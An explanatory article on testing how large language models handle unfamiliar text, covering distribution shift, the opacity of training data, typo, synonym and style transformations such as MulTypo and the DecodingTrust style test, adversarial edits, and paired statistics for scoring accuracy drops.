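# Testing how large language models handle unfamiliar text: synthetic transformations and material newer than the training data

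## Why closed training data makes generalisation hard to test

Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data unlike the data it learned from. This is difficult for large language models because testers need to know what the training data was to pick text unlike it, and developers rarely publish that data. Instead, some evaluators rewrite existing test questions with unusual wording, while others ask about things that happened after the training data ends.

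The developer of a language model collects a very large body of writing, the pretraining data, and adjusts the model's internal parameters until it predicts each next token well. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the tokeniser is the component that cuts text into tokens. If a common word is misspelled, for example with two letters swapped, the tokeniser may cut it into several tokens instead of leaving it whole. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between answers, so that it follows instructions.

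### Distributions and shifts

A distribution assigns a probability to every example that could appear in a dataset. For film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it gives the probability of each review and of each label for that review. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the training distribution as $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ and the test distribution as $P_{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the correct answer. The test is in-distribution if the two are equal, and there is a distribution shift if they differ. Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution that differs markedly from the training distribution. What counts as "markedly" is a matter of judgement, because any two collections of text differ somewhat and the formula sets no threshold.

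An ordinary test cannot reveal what a shift will cost. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits a model's error on a new distribution $Q$ into two parts:

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

Here $R_P(f)$ is the expected error of the model $f$ under the training distribution $P$, and $\Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$ is the increase in expected error when moving from $P$ to $Q$. Scoring the model on data held out from the training set gives an estimate of $R_P(f)$ but no information about $\Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$.

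How much a shift hurts performance depends on what changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input doesn't. For example, the reviews may get longer or sloppier, but a positive review is still positive. Under concept shift, the link between input and answer changes, as when an election gives "Who is the prime minister?" a new answer. Zhao also proves that no learner can be guaranteed to handle some shifts. Suppose the test contains a kind of input that never occurs in training, and nothing ties the answers there to answers elsewhere. Then two possible worlds can agree on all the training data but disagree on those inputs. The learner would produce the same model in both worlds, so the model must be wrong in at least one. A bad score on unfamiliar text therefore counts against the model only if the training data gave it some basis for the right answers.

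### When the tester knew the training set

Before chatbots, researchers usually trained the models they tested, so they could easily arrange for the test text to differ from the training text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, did this with seven datasets and thirteen models. Their simplest experiment used two sets of film reviews. SST-2 contains short reviews by experts, and IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They trained each model to label reviews from one set as positive or negative, then tested it on the same task with new reviews from that set and with reviews from the other set, which differed in length, style and vocabulary.

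Some of their results for models that learned from IMDb, as percentages of correct labels:

| Model | Tested on IMDb | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (counts words, ignores order) | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM (reads word by word) with word2vec word vectors | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec word vectors | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT Base (pretrained on general text) | 91.8 | 87.6 |
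| RoBERTa (pretrained on more text than BERT) | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The LSTM looks nearly as good as BERT when tested only on IMDb. In-distribution tests like this could not have shown that it loses 26 percentage points on SST-2 and drops below the bag of words, a much cruder method.

Other shifts in the same study had little effect on accuracy. A BERT model trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on telephone transcripts and 82.3% on letters. A change that looks obvious to a human reader may not make the task harder for the model, so its effect has to be measured.

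The design worked because the tester had chosen the training set. That SST-2 was new to a model trained on IMDb was a fact about the experiment, and nobody had to argue for it. Strictly, this held only for the models without pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa had already read a great deal of general text, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point to RoBERTa's larger pretraining set as a likely reason for its advantage over BERT. (Sheer quantity cannot be the whole explanation. They note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, came from about 840 billion tokens against BERT's 3 billion, and the models built on GloVe mostly coped worse.)

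Yu and colleagues object more generally that if a pretrained model has already been trained on the test data, or on similar text, its score reflects the distance between the test and everything it has learned from, including the pretraining data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation, treats the location of the shift as a basic property of any such test because it determines what researchers can learn from the test. The shift may lie between training and test data, or between pretraining and test data. Someone who types a question into a finished chatbot has done no training, so the only shift they can study is between the question and whatever data the developer used.

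### What outsiders can find out about the training data

A developer's training data now includes most of the public web and a good deal of other text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over three thousand times what BERT was trained on. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, private datasets, conversations with ChatGPT users whose settings allow it, and text written by earlier OpenAI models. In the form's field for the most relevant websites, OpenAI listed only categories, such as academic repositories and community sites.

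OpenAI was legally required to publish even this much. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the official form as a common minimal baseline. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin keeps a running assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to lack one. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its top grades went to much smaller projects, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss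 model Apertus.

The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version, and that none of those assessed by August 2026 listed the specific websites they had crawled. This is the worst gap for a tester. Common Crawl issues a new version periodically, so nobody can look up which pages went in without knowing the version. Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but the scores do not suggest that developers are becoming more open.

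The film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDb are old, public and widely copied, so a current model may well have been trained on them, labels included. Researchers call the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in the training data contamination. A tester who suspects it usually cannot confirm it or rule it out. Nor can testers usually establish whether the training data included a style of writing or a particular spelling mistake. Zhao warns that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Experiments used to be set up so that the model had not seen the test material, but this is now an assumption that needs evidence.

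To be sure that typos would be new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. The model read single characters, so that a typo could not also change how the text was split up, and it saw errors only after training, one per affected word. This establishes that typos were new to the small model, but not whether they are new to GPT-6 Astra. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, could verify that its items were OOD for a model only if that model's training data was published.

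### Two substitutes and what they assume

In *DecodingTrust*, a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded that existing test sets were unsuitable for testing generalisation because the models' training data was closed. They used both synthetically transformed text and material newer than the training data instead.

One way to test generalisation without access to the training data is to edit a test item. In an invented example, the review "A tense and beautifully acted film" becomes "A tence and beautifuly acted flim" and keeps its positive label. The tester assumes that the edit makes the text rare in the training data and does not change the correct answer.

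Testing a model on edited text assumes that the edit makes the text unfamiliar and leaves the correct answer unchanged, and either assumption can fail. Misspelt film reviews are common on the web, so a few typos may not make a review unfamiliar. More elaborate edits, such as rewriting the review in an archaic style, seem more likely to work, but according to OpenAI's summary, the company uses models to generate extra training data in domains, languages, tasks and formats where such data is scarce. A format that is rare on the web may therefore be less rare in the training data, and outsiders cannot tell. An edit can also change the correct answer, as when one wrong letter turns "The film is not boring" into "The film is now boring". A model that changes its verdict has read the sentence correctly, but a tester who misses the change in meaning will mark it wrong.

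Some indirect evidence of rarity is available. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to each token as it came. High perplexity suggests that similar text was scarce in training. The researchers checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data. This is decent support for the method, though carrying it over to closed models takes a further step of faith.

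The other substitute is to test a model on text written after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues print a multiple-choice question, dated 22 January 2021, on how many members of the National Guard had gone to Washington for Joe Biden's inauguration two days before. A model whose training text stopped in December 2020 cannot have read the figure. This relies on a very safe assumption, that a model cannot learn from text before it exists. A question about last month's news works the same way for a current model.

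Uncertainty about a model's cutoff, the point at which its training data ends, weakens tests that use newer material. The stated cutoff is the date the developer announces, while the effective cutoff is the measured date at which the model's knowledge of a given subject ends. Parts of the training data can also end on different dates. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran to May 2026, but some of the other data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in Europe. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) likewise lists datasets with differing cutoff dates, some of them running into July 2026, the month of release. A question about June 2026 may or may not be new to these models. The tester also has to switch off web search so that the model can't look up the answer.

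New questions also stay OOD for only a limited time. Yu and colleagues give the example of ObjectNet, a dataset built from newly taken photographs so that no existing model could have trained on them. A later developer could still collect those photographs, or similar ones, from the web. Likewise, a news question is OOD for models that predate it but becomes ordinary training material for later ones.

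### Three questions under one name

"Handles unfamiliar text" can mean at least three things: that a model copes with odd wording, that it can do a familiar task on new items, or that it recognises the limits of its knowledge. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), similarly lists noisy input, out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and the reliability of outputs as separate dimensions of robustness. It also notes that these dimensions interact, because unfamiliar input can go beyond what a model knows and so make it more likely to make things up.

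Older evidence suggests that a model can be better at handling unfamiliar text without being better at detecting it. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave their SST-2 classifiers text unrelated to film reviews, such as newsgroup posts, and checked whether the classifiers became less confident. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the unrelated text, then counted how many genuine reviews it also flagged. The average was 88% for the bag-of-words model, which makes the threshold useless. It was 30.5% for BERT Large and 43% for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was the better of the two at labelling reviews from the unfamiliar set. On another measure, which does not depend on a single threshold, the two were level.

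The choice of test item determines which ability the test measures. The misspelt review tests how the model handles unfamiliar wording. A correctly spelt review published last month, of a film released last month, tests whether the model can do a familiar task on new items, since classifying the review as negative requires no recent facts. The inauguration question, put to a model with an earlier cutoff, tests whether the model can identify a question it lacks the information to answer. If the question has four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and those correct answers are not evidence of this ability.

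Scoring has to treat these two cases differently, most of all when a model declines to answer. "I don't know" is a failure on the misspelt review, because the review contains everything the model needs, but it is the best available answer to the inauguration question.

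## Making a transformed test set

To make unfamiliar test items from familiar ones, a tester picks the items, chooses an edit, marks what the edit must not touch, decides how much to change, fixes the random choices and logs the result. The example throughout is an invented film review labelled "positive": "Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute film a beautiful ending."

### Preparing the items

The base items should have answers that nobody would dispute. If people already disagree about whether a review is positive, a model that changes its answer after an edit may have rated both answers about equally likely before it. The tester also needs scores for the unedited versions of the same items. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework of tests that range from misspellings to dialect, compares each edited set only with its originals. It has about 100 edited items for each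 kind of edit and task, so on most tasks one item changes a score by about one point.

The choice of edit depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester might add typos to evaluate a chatbot whose users type in a hurry, or use an archaic style to produce text that is rare in the training data. Some edits leave the item's wording unchanged. Besides using typos and paraphrases, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) pads questions with quotation marks or blank lines and adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

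Some parts of an item have to stay unchanged, usually the numbers, names, answer and multiple-choice labels. Changing one digit in a maths problem makes it a different problem. In SQuAD, a reading test where the model copies its answer out of a passage, replacing a word in the answer with a synonym makes the stored answer wrong. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, therefore had a language model swap words for synonyms but told it to leave the answer string alone. The task instructions should normally stay unchanged too, because a model that can't understand them will fail for a reason other than the one being tested.

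Technical terms are easy to overlook when deciding what must stay unchanged. Kostić and colleagues also told their editing model to keep specialist terminology, but it still changed "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" in the answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Using a program to keep listed terms unchanged is safer than relying on an instruction that a model may ignore. In the example review, the name and the "90" stay fixed.

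Severity is how much of an item the tester edits, usually the share of its words. The review has ten words, so a severity of 40% means four changes. At 10%, a four-word review gets 0.4 changes, which rounds to none, and untouched items like this make a model look more robust than it is. It's better to test several levels. When Romanou and colleagues put more and more typos into questions for two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily. When they added more spaces and blank lines around the question, accuracy mostly held steady or drifted up and down, so testing only one level could have wrongly suggested that padding helps or that it hurts.

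Most editing programs choose words and letters at random, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same edits, so every model is tested on the same text. A seed is less reliable when a hosted language model does the editing, since the company may update the model. Saving the edited text solves this problem. The tester should also repeat the test with a few different seeds to see how much of the result is due to chance.

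A useful log includes the original, the edited text, each replacement, the seed, and the requested and achieved severity. Kostić and colleagues had their editing model return a list of word pairs with each rewritten item, so a person can check the changes without rereading everything. If the tester applies two edits one after another, the log should also include their order. Romanou and colleagues tried pairs of edits on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit did, and reversing the order could change the result substantially.

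The table shows what the main kinds of edit would do to the example review if all went well.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute fikm a beautiful ending. |
| Extra letter | Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute filmn a beautiful ending. |
| Missing letter | Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute film a beutiful ending. |
| Swapped letters | Mara Lindt gave this queit 90-minute film a beautiful ending. |
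| Extra space | Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute film a beau tiful ending. |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | Mara Lindt gave this quiet 90-minute movie a beautiful conclusion. |
| Synonyms from word vectors | Mara Lindt gave this calm 90-minute film a gorgeous ending. |
| Synonyms from a prompted model | Mara Lindt gave this understated 90-minute film a lovely ending. |
| Syntax | Mara Lindt gave a beautiful ending to this quiet 90-minute film. |
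| Paraphrase | This quiet film from Mara Lindt runs for 90 minutes and ends beautifully. |
| Tweet style | mara lindt really gave this quiet 90-minute film the most beautiful ending |
| Biblical style | And Mara Lindt gave unto this quiet 90-minute film a beautiful ending. |

### Typos from a real keyboard

People usually make typos by hitting a neighboring key, missing a key, pressing two keys at once, or typing two letters in the wrong order because one hand got ahead of the other. The simplest typo program instead replaces a random letter with any other letter, a mistake people rarely make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates human typos using the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages.

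MulTypo first multiplies the number of words by the chosen typo rate and rounds, which gives the number of typos to insert. It then picks a word $w$ with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'} \sqrt{|w'|}}$$

where $|w|$ is the number of letters in the word and the sum runs over the words in the text, because longer words attract more typos. With the name and "90-minute" protected, "beautiful" has about a 20% chance of getting the first typo in the example review and "a" about 7%. Next the program picks a position in the word, favouring the middle and end, where people slip more often, and one of four operations:

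- replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key
- inserting an extra letter
- deleting a letter
- swapping two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them

MulTypo can turn "quiet" into "queit", since the right hand types the "i" and the left hand the "e". After each typo, it halves that word's sampling weight, which spreads the errors out but still allows two in one word. A typo rate of 40% can therefore leave fewer than 40% of the words misspelt. MulTypo skips digits and number words such as "three" or "million". This makes the text slightly less realistic, which Zhao and colleagues accept to avoid changing the sums in maths problems.

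In a test of how realistic MulTypo's errors are, people read 30 sentences in their own language, half with MulTypo errors and half with errors from a naive program that ignored keyboard layout. On average, English speakers judged 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 from the naive program. The difference was statistically significant in every language except Arabic.

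Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, in a basic pretrained version and a version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of multiple-choice questions, school maths and translation. Typos lowered scores in all three families, by amounts that varied a lot between tasks. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another about as well as they did without typos, but their score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45. The instruction-trained Gemma models' maths score fell from around 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate. Qwen's results were broadly similar on a harder test built from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions.

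Larger models scored higher and usually lost a smaller share of their clean score. At a 10% rate, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but Qwen's smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and its middle one lost 8.2%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores without making them more robust. Putting more worked examples in the prompt didn't reduce the loss either.

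How the tester makes the typos turned out to matter as much as how many there are. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model the same maths problems with naive typos, with real corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and with MulTypo errors. Its scores, averaged over languages:

| Typo rate | Naive typos | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
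| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At the highest typo rate, the model scored more than three times as high with MulTypo errors as with naive ones, so a typo rate means little unless the tester also names the program that made the typos. The Wikipedia column needs some caution because some of those edits replace whole words with words of different meaning, so some answers marked wrong may be right for the altered problem.

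Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they saw similar ones in pretraining. If so, making typos more realistic also makes them more familiar to the model. Keyboard typos are then the better choice for testing how a chatbot will do with real users, but naive typos may be better for testing a model on text unlike its training data. Even MulTypo's realistic typos cover only part of real typing, because it models physical keyboards and leaves out phones and autocorrect. It also can't handle Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list.

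### Replacing words

Synonym swaps change a text's vocabulary without introducing misspellings. The oldest source of synonyms is a dictionary such as WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes replacing a random share of the eligible words in each text with synonyms from these sets. The share sets the severity of the transformation, and accuracy fell gradually as it rose. This method needs few resources, and anyone can repeat it. Its weakness is that a word belongs to a separate set for each of its meanings, so a program that draws from all the sets may choose a synonym for the wrong meaning. For example, it may replace "film," meaning a movie, with a word for a thin sheet of plastic.

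Word vectors offer another source. Each word gets a list of numbers learned from the contexts it appears in, and the program looks for words whose vectors point in a similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the two words appear in similar contexts, but opposites often do too. "A beautiful ending" and "an ugly ending" both occur in film reviews, so a program that doesn't check for opposites can swap "beautiful" for "ugly" and reverse the correct label.

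Neither method takes the rest of the sentence into account, at least in its basic form. "Silent" is a fair synonym for "quiet", but a silent film is one without recorded sound. Changing "quiet" to "silent" in a positive film review does no harm in a test of sentiment, but it would change the answer in a test that asks whether the film has spoken dialogue. Swaps can also break the grammar. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of language models as graders of student answers, used an automatic tool to make several kinds of edit, and synonym swaps reduced the grader's reliability most. But the grader sometimes marked an answer wrong because the swap had changed its meaning or garbled its grammar. In those cases the edit was at fault, and the model may have graded the edited answer correctly.

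A prompted language model uses the whole sentence as context, so it usually avoids the plastic film. It can also make unrequested changes that a tester can't easily predict, as the Maslow question shows. To limit these changes, Otmakhova and colleagues measure the Levenshtein distance between the original and the edit, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. They discard any item that changed more than the edit called for. People then check that the remaining text is fluent and has the intended change, and for most kinds of edit 70–90% of items pass.

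### Rewriting whole sentences

A syntax edit rearranges a sentence but keeps most of its words. Kostić and colleagues use a parser, a program that finds the subject, verb and objects of a sentence, to identify which changes are possible, and then use a language model to make one. To make an active sentence passive, for example, they require a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have". The last condition rules out sentences like "A beautiful ending is had by the film". Across the 23 models they tested, syntax edits generally reduced performance less than synonym swaps did.

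A paraphrase may change both words and structure, and so may a style edit, which aims at a particular kind of writing. Testers usually have a language model write both, but the model may produce text that is easy for it and similar models to process. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions, and some open models scored slightly higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. They suggest that GPT-4o may have tidied up the language. Otmakhova and colleagues looked for a related problem in GPT-4o, which wrote their edits and was also one of the models they tested. They found no clear relation between how well it produced a kind of edit and how well it handled that edit. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that GPT-4o makes text easier by tidying it.

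The evidence appears to conflict on which family of edits does the most damage. Romanou and colleagues tested models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each family, they recorded the drop in score from its most harmful edit and averaged this over the six sets. Word-level edits, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 percentage points, and paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to word-level edits and 5.7 to paraphrases. Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent edits generally did more harm than misspellings. They tested five models on about 100 school maths problems each. Of the 500 cases, a spelling edit changed whether the model was right in 4, a rewrite in Singaporean English did so in 15, and a rewrite in casual English did so in 20.

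The two results are compatible because the edits differ in more than type. A FLUKE spelling edit is a minimal change, while a dialect edit can alter most of a sentence. A paraphrase by GPT-4o is probably in ordinary standard English, which is about as familiar as text can be to a language model. Knowing whether an edit is a typo or a paraphrase is not enough to predict how much it will hurt performance, which also depends on the edit's severity, how unusual the resulting text is, and the task.

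### The DecodingTrust style experiment

The best-known template for a style test comes from *DecodingTrust*. Wang and colleagues took 872 sentences from the film-review set SST-2, edited each in ten ways, and asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each edited sentence was positive or negative.

Two of the ten edits worked on single words. One added common noise such as misspellings and extra spaces, and the other swapped modern words for Shakespearean ones, such as "doth" for "do". For the other eight, a paraphrasing model rewrote the whole sentence as a tweet, as Shakespeare, as the Bible or as Romantic poetry, with two settings of $p$ for each style. The setting controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing each token. At $p=0$ it always takes the most probable next token. At $p=0.6$ it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least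 0.6, then draws one of them at random. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it chooses between the first two. The higher setting should produce text closer to the target style and further from the original.

GPT-3.5 labelled 88.65% of the original sentences correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 94.38%. These scores fell to 87.39% and 93.81% with common noise, and to 83.26% and 92.66% with Shakespearean words. The table gives the scores for the sentences that the paraphrasing model rewrote.

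| Style | GPT-3.5, $p=0$ | GPT-3.5, $p=0.6$ | GPT-4, $p=0$ | GPT-4, $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 82.00 | 80.96 | 90.37 | 90.60 |
| Shakespeare | 80.05 | 64.56 | 89.11 | 83.14 |
| Bible | 70.99 | 63.07 | 84.52 | 83.14 |
| Romantic poetry | 68.58 | 69.27 | 86.01 | 85.78 |

Common noise reduced the number of sentences GPT-4 got right by five, out of 872. The Bible style at $p=0.6$ reduced it by 98 and lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 63%, when guessing would get about half. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 copes better than GPT-3.5 with unfamiliar styles, and that less common styles do more harm. The first conclusion looks solid, since GPT-4 was more accurate on every version of the sentences and its accuracy usually fell less.

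The second is harder to establish because the rewriting also damaged the sentences. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) print all ten versions of one review in their paper on *aiXamine*, a platform for testing the safety of language models. The original describes a film "laced with humor" that takes a refreshingly serious look at young women. The Bible version at $p=0$ ends with "a few touches of the lace of the skirt". One of the Shakespearean versions calls the look "soberly sad", which is no longer clearly praise. The word-level edit also turned "look at young women" into "behold at young distaff", apparently because it used a word-list entry for the verb "look" to replace the noun.

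The tweets help a little to separate the effect of style from that of paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues included them as a style that is common online and so less likely to be unfamiliar. GPT-4 still lost about four points on them, which suggests that paraphrasing lowers scores whatever the style. At $p=0.6$, GPT-4 scored a further 7.5 points lower in the Bible style, and this is the better estimate of the effect of the unusual style. It is still probably too high, because the paraphrasing model may have garbled the Bible versions more than the tweets. The value of $p$ is also not a dependable measure of severity, since raising it lowered GPT-4's score by six points in the Shakespeare style but made almost no difference in Romantic poetry.

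Wang and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that gives some idea of how much of the loss came from the style itself. They put eight labelled reviews in the prompt before the question, either in ordinary English or in the style of the test sentence, using the $p=0.6$ versions. In the Bible style, GPT-3.5 went from 63.1% with no examples to 65.0% with ordinary ones and 71.3% with biblical ones. The Shakespeare and poetry styles showed similar gains. Examples cannot restore meaning that the paraphrase destroyed, so at least part of GPT-3.5's trouble was probably with the style. GPT-4 gained much less in the Bible style, going from 83.1% with no examples to 83.2% with ordinary ones and 84.6% with biblical ones. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 could already handle the style, and that many of its remaining errors were on sentences that were no longer clearly positive or negative. To check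 this, people would need to label the rewritten sentences without seeing the originals.

In April 2025, Deniz and colleagues were still using the test set as the only test of OOD robustness on their platform, which had assessed more than 50 models by then. They give its size as 9,592 sentences, which matches the 872 originals plus ten edited versions of each. The set has been public since 2023, so models may have seen it in training, and anyone repeating the experiment today would do better to apply the method to new reviews than to reuse the sentences.

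### Random edits and worst-case edits

All the edits so far are ones that the tester applies without looking at how the model responds. They estimate how the model does on average. For $N$ items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and an edit $t$ drawn at random, the average accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_t\big(f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

A tester can also try many edits on each item and keep one that makes the model fail. This estimates the worst case over a set $T$ of allowed edits:

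$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The term after "min" is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so an item counts as correct only if the model answers correctly after every allowed edit. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same model. If a random typo makes a model misjudge a review 5% of the time, its average accuracy on that review is 95%. But if someone tries 50 different typos, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a mistake is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The average is the right measure for ordinary users, who don't choose their typos, while the worst case matters when someone is trying to get past the model, as a spammer does with a filter.

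AdvGLUE is a benchmark of edits found by this kind of search, made from standard language-understanding tasks that include film reviews. Wang and colleagues used it alongside their style test and built a harder successor, AdvGLUE++. They ran five search methods against three open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Some methods find the words that matter most to the model's answer, then try typos or close synonyms there until the answer changes. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts. GPT-4 scored 78.2% on AdvGLUE and 55.6% on the AdvGLUE++ texts made against Alpaca. These scores aren't comparable with the 93.81% for random noise, because they measure something different. They also don't show GPT-4's worst case, since the search targeted other models. A search run directly against GPT-4 would probably have found more failures.

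Brittlebench falls between the two approaches. Romanou and colleagues apply each edit on a fixed list to a whole benchmark, then report the model's highest and lowest accuracy across the edits. This shows which kind of edit lowers accuracy most overall. The test is milder than searching for the worst edit for each question, because one kind of edit is rarely the worst for every question.

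## Scoring the change and checking that the answer still holds

After a model has answered both the original and the edited items, the tester can compare the two sets of answers. A lower score on the edited items may mean that the model handles the new wording poorly, but it may also be due to chance or to edits that made some items invalid. Statistical methods can account for chance, but the tester has to check the items themselves to find invalid ones.

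### Drops and flips

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the edited versions, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the original accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 70% has an accuracy drop of 10 points and a relative drop of 12.5%. A model that falls from 40% to 35% has an accuracy drop of 5 points but the same relative drop. The phrase "a 10% drop" is ambiguous unless the paper names the measure.

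Multiple-choice questions add a complication, because guessing earns 25% on a four-option test. If $a$ is the accuracy before the edit and $a'$ the accuracy after it, the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost is

$$\frac{a-a'}{a-0.25}$$

This is 18% for the model that fell from 80% to 70%, and 33% for the one that fell from 40% to 35%.

An average drop can also hide a lot of movement. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right before the edit and 775 after it:

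| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong before the edit | 35 | 165 |

Of the 1,000 questions, 60 changed from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by (60 − 35)/1,000, or 2.5 points. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, is at least 95/1,000, or 9.5%. It is higher if the model gave two different wrong answers to any of the 165 questions it got wrong both times.

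Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave 34 models the originals and the paraphrases. On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions. However, a model that ignores the question and always picks the same option will also keep the same answer and accuracy when questions are paraphrased. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracy, to two decimal places, on each of the six benchmarks, and averaged 24%, which is what would happen if all four always picked the same option.

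Another measure is the share of questions a model gets right in both versions, which is 74% in the invented example. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *PertEval*, call this consistent accuracy. They paraphrased exam questions and changed their format, for instance by reordering the options. GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.3% on the original questions and 59.2% on the altered ones, a drop of 22.1 points, and it got 55.5% right in both versions. Li and colleagues conclude that the original test overestimated the model by 25.8 points, the gap between 81.3 and 55.5. Consistent accuracy can never exceed the score on either version, and it would fall below both scores even if the tester asked identical questions twice and the model's answers varied a little.

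### Separating the drop from chance

Because the model answers the same items twice, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the items that changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect on average, each changed item would be equally likely to have gone either way. The test measures how far the split departs from that:

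$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 60 and 35 this gives 6.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, a split this uneven would come up about once in a hundred tests if the edit made no difference. An approximate 95% interval for the drop, with $N$ items, is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

In the example, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 points. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would get an interval from about −1.1 to 6.1 and might wrongly conclude there was no evidence of a drop.

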